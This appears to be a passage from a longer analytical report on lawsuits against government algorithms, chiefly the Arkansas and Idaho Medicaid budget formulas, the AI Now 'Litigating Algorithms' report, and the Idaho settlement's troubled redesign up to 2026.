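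Eppink wanted more than disclosure. According to IHPI, he argued in 2018 that a system isn't doing its job if it is too complex for the people it affects to understand. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor whose system Arkansas had adopted, called this argument "really strange." He said his washing machine isn't simple either, and at some point people have to trust that experts chose a sensible method. Fries is right that a more complicated formula may fit people's needs better. But the owner of a washing machine can check the result by looking at the clothes, while Jacobs's son couldn't tell from the number 35 whether anyone had calculated it correctly.

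### Code, data and experts

The report's best argument for access to code is the Arkansas case, in which the formula mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. The plaintiffs' side discovered this only during the litigation, after carefully examining the code and technical documents. The report presents such errors as a successful basis for a legal challenge, which overstates their part in the Arkansas rulings. Marshall ruled on the state's explanation to Jacobs, and Griffen ruled on the state's notice to the public.

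The D.C. lawyers challenged the SAVRY without any code. They obtained its questions and scoring method, looked for research that supported it, and found two studies, one two decades old and the other an unpublished master's thesis. The juvenile court had used the assessment since 2004, and nobody had challenged it until 2018.

"Litigating Algorithms" calls experts essential but doesn't give the presenters' answers on whether they hired theirs before or after suing. Eppink told Stanley that his side hired its experts once it had the state's formula, though hiring them earlier seems sensible because an expert can tell lawyers what to ask for.

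Experts can also hurt the side that hires them. SAS let the Houston teachers' expert review its system only under tight restrictions, and the expert's inability to reproduce the scores became some of the teachers' best evidence. But the expert also conceded that the scores correlate with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising test scores. Smith cited that concession when he rejected the claim that the ratings were irrational.

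### The assumptions behind a formula

The workshop's panel of experts advised lawyers to examine a system's framework, meaning its assumptions about the world, as well as the code that implements them. Using Arkansas as their example, they said the framework failed to identify cerebral palsy and diabetes and the software also had several coding errors. The Markup (2020) blames the vendor that installed the system for inadvertently failing to account for the two conditions properly, an error that lowered the hours of hundreds of people. If that is right, the panel's main example of a flawed framework was an installation error.

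The advice is still good. Rating teachers by test scores alone ignores class size and language barriers. The SAVRY counts "parental criminality" and "community disorganization" against a child, and both may partly reflect where police patrol and who could rent or buy a home in each neighborhood.

Whether a court will accept this kind of criticism depends on the legal question. Smith considered the accuracy of the calculation separately from the meaning of the score. The teachers did well on accuracy but lost on the score's meaning, because a government policy needs only a rational basis. Under Daubert, the judge must decide whether the method is reliable, so criticism of its assumptions is more likely to succeed. The Idaho case is the exception among the suits against agencies, because Winmill found the budget tool itself too unreliable to be constitutional.

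### Redesign with the people affected

The AI Now Institute wanted agencies to let the people affected by a failed system help redesign it. It also suggested an "advocacy-based algorithm" built around those people's needs. It had little evidence that this would work, since Idaho's redesign was still under way, and it admitted that agencies often resist.

De Liban told the 2019 workshop that the Arkansas department had developed its next system without public transparency and had replaced the word "algorithm" with phrases like "tiering logic." The department made some improvements, giving nurses modest discretion over hours and protecting some people with severe disabilities from cuts. But the department found about 30% of participants ineligible at their latest assessment, even though, by De Liban's account, neither the eligibility criteria nor the people's conditions had changed. De Liban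 represents people who lost care, and Richardson and colleagues don't include the department's reply. Fries also criticized how Arkansas had introduced his system in 2016. He had recommended phasing in any cuts and leaving room for human adjustments, and he said that Arkansas officials ignored him.

### The report's doubts

The AI Now Institute warned that these cases take a lot of money and work. Legal Aid of Arkansas asked for $151,560 in legal fees for a single client in the federal case. Marshall awarded half of that, because Legal Aid had lost some claims and he considered some of the work unnecessary, and added $8,007.30 in costs. Even if it wins, a nonprofit has to pay its lawyers for a year or more before it recovers any of that money. Sinha makes a similar point about T.K., whose well-resourced public defenders were willing to bring a challenge that the law didn't support.

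The report also expected claims about missing notice to get harder as algorithms become familiar. The Arkansas case showed a more immediate weakness, since an agency can fix a bad notice and keep using the formula. Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program told the 2019 workshop that some judges seemed reluctant to examine the tools at all. She added that better notices don't solve the problem of wrong decisions that discourage people from appealing. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, argues that agencies now send notices whose stated "reason" is a code nobody can contest. That is a fair criticism of relying on due process alone. The Idaho case shows that a challenge to notices can grow into a challenge to the formula, but that took four years and three experts.

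The panel's broadest worry was that arguing about faulty formulas distracts from underfunding. A formula can make a shortage look like a technical result, and policymakers may welcome that because it spares them a hard choice. Fries made a similar point in the formula's defense, saying that perhaps everybody should get much more care, but an algorithm lets officials do what they can with the money they have. Even a perfect formula would divide too small a budget, and none of these lawsuits made a legislature spend more.

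Most of the lawyers at the workshop had won, so their cases don't show how often such suits succeed, and the report calls Houston one of the few successful challenges of its kind. Smith's opinion cites three cases in other states where teachers had lost on substantive due process, and a Wisconsin ruling that let a judge consider a computed risk score at sentencing. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, an expert witness for the Houston teachers, was more optimistic. She told the 2019 workshop that there had been 15 lawsuits over teacher ratings and that most of the ratings had been defeated when challenged. She may have been counting settlements and policy changes as defeats.

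### Eppink's view in 2017

A year before the workshop, Eppink told Stanley that Idaho's unquestioning trust in its spreadsheet came from a bias everyone has toward computed results, and he suspected the same thing was happening around the world. He said that testing a formula properly is expensive, and he doubted a Medicaid agency would pay for it unless a lawsuit made its mistakes costly. He thought the same of companies that predict who will repay a loan or commit another crime.

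The other cases fit his first point. Houston never audited the scores it bought. New York's crime lab found a problem with its program's math in 2011 and rewrote part of the code, then resumed casework without another full validation study.

His second point depends on how much a lawsuit costs the agency. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's policy research director, said in MuckRock's *In case after case, courts reshape the rules around AI* that some agencies learn only after spending millions that automation may not be the best solution. But the federal case in Arkansas cost the state about $84,000 in fees and costs, or roughly $10 for each of the program's approximately 8,000 participants, which gives an agency little reason to test its system. By contrast, Idaho estimated that restoring everyone's budget would cost more than $16 million.

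## After 2018: Idaho's replacement system and the report's influence

The AI Now Institute's "Litigating Algorithms," published in September 2018, expressed hope that Idaho's redesign of its budget tool would guide other states. Idaho had been working on the replacement for about twenty months by then, but by late 2026 it had only reached a pilot. The spreadsheet that Winmill ruled unconstitutional in 2016 still calculates budgets, though a settlement protects people from most of the cuts it would make.

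### The 2016 settlement

The two sides filed their settlement in September 2016, and Winmill approved it the following January. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), the department admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to build a new system for setting budgets, called a "resource allocation model." The two sides jointly chose the Human Services Research Institute (HSRI) as an outside consultant. They listed 24 steps, from choosing a new assessment to training case managers, and aimed to finish within 24 months of HSRI's first meeting with the department. If the work took more than 36 months and they couldn't agree on a deadline, the plaintiffs could ask the court to set one.

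The agreement also required the department to encourage participants and their guardians to take part throughout the redesign. The department had to ask for their comments at least every six months and write to them in clear language.

Until the new model was ready, the department would keep using the old tool, but each person would get the higher of the tool's figure and their "injunction budget," meaning their highest budget since July 1, 2011. This helped newcomers less because they had no earlier budget. They could appeal, and the agreement set out the "health and safety" standard that the department had never defined. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, Medicaid trains and pays service coordinators and support brokers to act as suitable representatives in these appeals.

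### How the new model would have set budgets

HSRI led a work group that compared three assessments. Its members included department staff, the ACLU of Idaho and Disability Rights Idaho. The department chose the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult (SIS-A), published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). The department asked for public comments on the whole model from November 26 to December 31, 2021, as OPEN MINDS's *Idaho Medicaid Releases Plans For A New Resource Allocation Model* (2021) reported.

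The SIS-A is an interview about 49 activities, such as interacting with people in the community. The assessor rates each activity from 0 to 4 on three scales: what type of support the person needs, how often, and for how much of the day. The assessor and the participant try to agree on each rating before going on to the next.

The department would have used the ratings to put each person in a support level. It would then have combined that level with the person's living situation and the way they chose to receive services, and looked up a typical list of services in a table. The last step was multiplication and addition:

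Budget = (hours of first service × its rate) + (hours of second service × its rate) + …

Participants could dispute this much more easily than the regression formula in the old spreadsheet, because they could see how many hours of each service the department had assumed and explain why that wasn't enough. But the typical list might still be wrong for an unusual person. Eppink told the Senate in 2023 that, according to early data, the new budgets would meet the needs of 23% of one group of participants only "somewhat" and of another 23% "not at all." He didn't identify the group or give its size, so these figures can't be compared with Winmill's estimate that the old tool failed 10% to 15% of all participants.

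### The dispute over the manual

In late 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the department to let participants see the SIS-A user's manual, which tells assessors how to conduct the interview and choose ratings. AAIDD refused, although it sold the manual on its website for $130 and didn't make buyers prove they were qualified.

In early 2023 the department asked the court to keep the manual from participants. Its best argument was that each budget notice would already list the services, hours and rates behind the budget, and come with a report of every rating and the scoring key. The plaintiffs answered that someone whose budget fell still couldn't show that the assessor had broken the rules. They wanted the manual available only on request after a cut, to people who signed a form about copyright, much as the settlement had arranged for the SIB-R booklet.

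AAIDD gave notice in April that it would not renew its contract with the company that ran Idaho's assessments. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale then had the department ask whether AAIDD would accept the limited access the plaintiffs proposed. AAIDD answered that it would not let participants have the manual "under any circumstances."

Dale, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, ruled against the department on August 23, 2023. She applied the *Mathews* test and followed Winmill's reasoning about the SIB-R. The manual lists what an assessor should consider for each activity, and without it a participant couldn't effectively question the assessor. She doubted that the department's offer of a second assessment would help, since it might only postpone the problem.

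Dale's ruling was narrower than the ACLU of Idaho suggested when it announced that she had found the publisher's policy unconstitutional. She wrote that participants "may" need all or part of the manual once they have a right to appeal. Alternatively, she suggested, independent assessors who had the manual could help participants and testify for them.

In March 2024, Winmill took up the question again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho and let Dale's decision stand. He noted the department's earlier warning that the settlement process would "have to start over" if it lost. AAIDD would no longer work with Idaho, and the department had to look for another assessment.

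Eppink told the Senate that the department had chosen "another black box" even though participants and others had told it that transparency was essential. That criticism is a little unfair, because his own side had been in the work group that reviewed the SIS-A. Winmill later found that nobody seemed to have thought about the manual until the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for it. AI Now's advice to involve the people affected was sound, but involving them didn't prevent the problem here. Someone needed to ask the publisher what participants would be allowed to see before the state committed to using it.

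### Who was responsible for the delay

The new model was late before the dispute over the manual reached court. The 36 months ran out in early 2020, and that December Winmill set a deadline of June 2022. He later awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $115,380 for their work on getting that deadline. The department missed it too, and the plaintiffs eventually asked him to hold the department in contempt. His March 31, 2025 decision for the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho gives both sides' explanations.

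The department said it was nearly ready in May 2022 when "disaster struck." Idaho had accepted extra federal Medicaid money under the American Rescue Plan Act, the 2021 pandemic relief law, which barred the state from using the money to replace its own spending. According to the department, federal Medicaid officials said this condition meant it would have to run the old and new assessments side by side. The department thought two assessments would be too much for participants, so it decided to wait until the condition expired in March 2024. It also blamed the delay on AAIDD's refusal to share the manual and the plaintiffs' refusal to approve its plans for testing the model and finding suitable representatives.

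The plaintiffs said federal officials would have let Idaho go ahead as long as new participants got the higher of the two budgets. The company that ran the assessments had said it could find enough staff, and the department hadn't looked for money to pay for them.

Winmill considered the department's choice of the SIS-A reasonable. But he thought it should have asked him for more time instead of deciding to wait. It could also have asked him to approve the two plans when the plaintiffs wouldn't. He called whether it had done enough "a close call", but held the department in contempt.

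The department had also argued that it couldn't be in contempt because no court order required it to follow the settlement. The written order was indeed unsigned. Winmill had granted the two sides' request at the January 2017 hearing but forgotten to sign it. He corrected this with a retroactive order, and pointed out that the department had said in 2016 that the settlement would be part of a court decree.

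Winmill imposed a small penalty. He made the department pay the plaintiffs' reasonable monitoring fees for one year, although the settlement had left each side to pay its own lawyers for routine monitoring. The plaintiffs had also wanted each person's budget to be set by the cost of their approved service plan, with the old tool used only for people who asked for it. The department replied that this change would need approval from federal officials and the legislature, might lead to waiting lists, and would take as much work as a new tool. Winmill refused the plaintiffs' request because he thought the change would delay the permanent replacement.

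After thirteen years on the case, the judge wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements meant to reform whole departments. He had already appointed a special master, Ruby Moore, who runs the Georgia Advocacy Office, a disability rights organization. A special master is an outside expert who helps the two sides reach decisions and reports to the judge. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) lists what participants wanted from Moore, including that she "speak directly with members and treat us like human beings."

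### The position in late 2026

The second search gave participants a more direct role. By September 2025 the department had three assessments left and planned to have adults with disabilities and parents rate them, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. Eppink, Moore, and the department's lawyer all spoke at the meeting where this was announced.

The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare lists a final recommendation in February 2026, a special master's report on October 13 and information about a "LON Pilot" on October 21. The LON is apparently the assessment the department chose, but a pilot is still far from a working budget system. Sasha O'Connell, the department's deputy director, told state senators in March that the process would probably take several years, because the department first had to arrange a contract.

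O'Connell also gave a new reason for the delay. According to the Idaho Senate Health and Welfare Committee's *Minutes* (2026), she said the department had stopped work on the new tool in 2022 after deciding that it wasn't transparent enough. This is hard to reconcile with the court record. The department told Winmill that it had stopped because of the federal funding condition, and in 2023 it was still asking the court to keep the manual from participants.

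The senators were discussing money that the legislature had approved in 2022. About $67 million, mostly federal, was for new services that the settlement required. That was the closest any of the lawsuits in AI Now's 2018 report came to making a legislature spend more. The new services never started, and the money seems to have gone into higher rates for companies that support people in their homes. House Bill 863 proposed to take back the state's $21.8 million share by lowering those rates.

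Eppink was one of nine people who testified against the bill. Its supporters said the rates would still be 33% higher than in 2022. A week later, the Senate passed the bill 19 to 15 and sent it to Governor Brad Little, who had recommended the cut (States Newsroom, *Idaho Senate passes $22M in Medicaid disability budget cuts*, 2026). The settlement protects a participant's budget, but the budget is less useful if providers close because the state pays them too little.

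### Eppink's testimony to the Senate

On May 16, 2023, less than three weeks after AAIDD gave notice that it was leaving Idaho, Eppink testified before the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He said that decades-long class actions by poor families were "not a viable plan for AI governance" and asked for federal rules.

His most important proposal was to involve people in designing and testing the systems used to make decisions about them. He admitted that he had "failed again and again" to notice problems his clients faced every day, and had learned of many only by talking with them over the years. He also wanted agencies such as the one that runs Medicaid to decide whether a program should use an automated system, and to require independent audits before and after it starts. He thought people should be able to opt out or have an informed person check the result.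 He wanted the public to have the same information as the government about how a system works, even if a company claims it as a trade secret.

In 2017 Eppink saw lawsuits as the way to make agencies test their formulas. Six more years on the case seem to have convinced him that suing takes too long and reaches too few programs, but he still wanted people to have the right to sue if an agency's own protections failed.

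The Idaho case gives some reason to doubt that federal supervision would be enough. Federal Medicaid officials had accepted the first of the notices that Winmill later rejected. Any new rules would need to be much more specific about what an agency must explain and test.

In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2023), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho differed from Eppink in emphasis, telling the same committee that AI could make benefit programs faster and more accurate. He described a pilot at the Social Security Administration that grouped similar disability appeals so that staff could learn one area of law at a time. The agency reported that cases took 12% less time and that judges sent 7.5% fewer back to the staff attorneys. The pilot's software changed the order in which people worked on cases, whereas Idaho's formula set the amount a person could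 spend.

Ho thought the biggest obstacle was a shortage of technical staff, since fewer than 2% of new AI PhDs went to work in government. Idaho's experience supports him too, because a department with more statistical expertise might have noticed it was using only 733 of its 3,512 records. Ho also told the senators that 88% of federal agencies had failed to submit required plans on regulating AI, which is a problem for Eppink's proposal because new rules will do little if agencies ignore them.

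### The case's influence and the report's

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles from October 2022, refers to the lawsuit, and Eppink's testimony lists 20 law review and legal magazine articles that discuss or cite it. These references are evidence of the lawsuit's influence, but they don't show that the writers had read AI Now's report. One of the articles, by the law professor Frederick Schauer, came out in 2016, two years before the workshop, so at least one scholar found the case without AI Now's help.

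Two of the articles have a closer connection to AI Now. Jason Schultz wrote one with AI Now's co-founder Kate Crawford, and Rashida Richardson wrote the other. Schultz and Richardson also co-wrote AI Now's 2019 follow-up report. They certainly knew of the workshop, and it very likely affected what they wrote, but that is still influence within a small circle.

The clearest result of the 2018 report is its follow-up. AI Now held a second workshop, where Kevin De Liban and Elizabeth Edwards spoke again, and the resulting report discussed Idaho again and included Eppink's second thoughts about strategy. The follow-up shows that the lawyers found the comparison useful enough to continue, but it isn't independent evidence of the first report's influence, because AI Now produced both.

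There is less outside evidence of the report's influence. The Washington State courts' website has a copy of the 2018 report, but that doesn't show that a judge used it. Neither Dale's 2023 ruling nor Winmill's 2025 decision cites it. Eppink didn't mention it to the Senate either, though he had presented at the workshop and gave the Senate dozens of lines of footnotes.

The *Blueprint*'s first principle calls for consulting communities when developing a system, which resembles AI Now's advice on redesign. But it also resembles the Idaho settlement, which predates the report by two years, and many other groups were saying similar things. The report may have had more effect on how lawyers prepared their cases, through conversations and shared documents that don't appear in citations.

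### Benefit systems and federal rules in 2026

The SIS-A still shows how limited a court victory can be. When Dale ruled in 2023, 20 states and the District of Columbia used the scale, according to the ACLU of Idaho. Her decision doesn't bind courts in those places, and AAIDD could keep its manual from participants by giving up Idaho as a customer.

Nebraska's new assessment for people with developmental disabilities who want Medicaid services has drawn similar complaints. The state introduced it in 2025, and about a year later mental health professionals were pointing out errors in it, according to *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled* (Bamer, 2026). It is too early to say whether Nebraska's problems are like Idaho's, since an error could come from the questions, the assessors or the way the state turns answers into services.

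Federal rules specific to AI offer little protection to someone in either state. The *Blueprint* was never binding. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. The instructions covered the federal government's own systems, so they wouldn't apply to a state's Medicaid spreadsheet.

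The older due process and Medicaid rules on notices and hearings apply whether a decision came from a nurse, a spreadsheet or an AI model. Eppink had asked for an independent audit before a state starts using a formula, but these rules don't require one.
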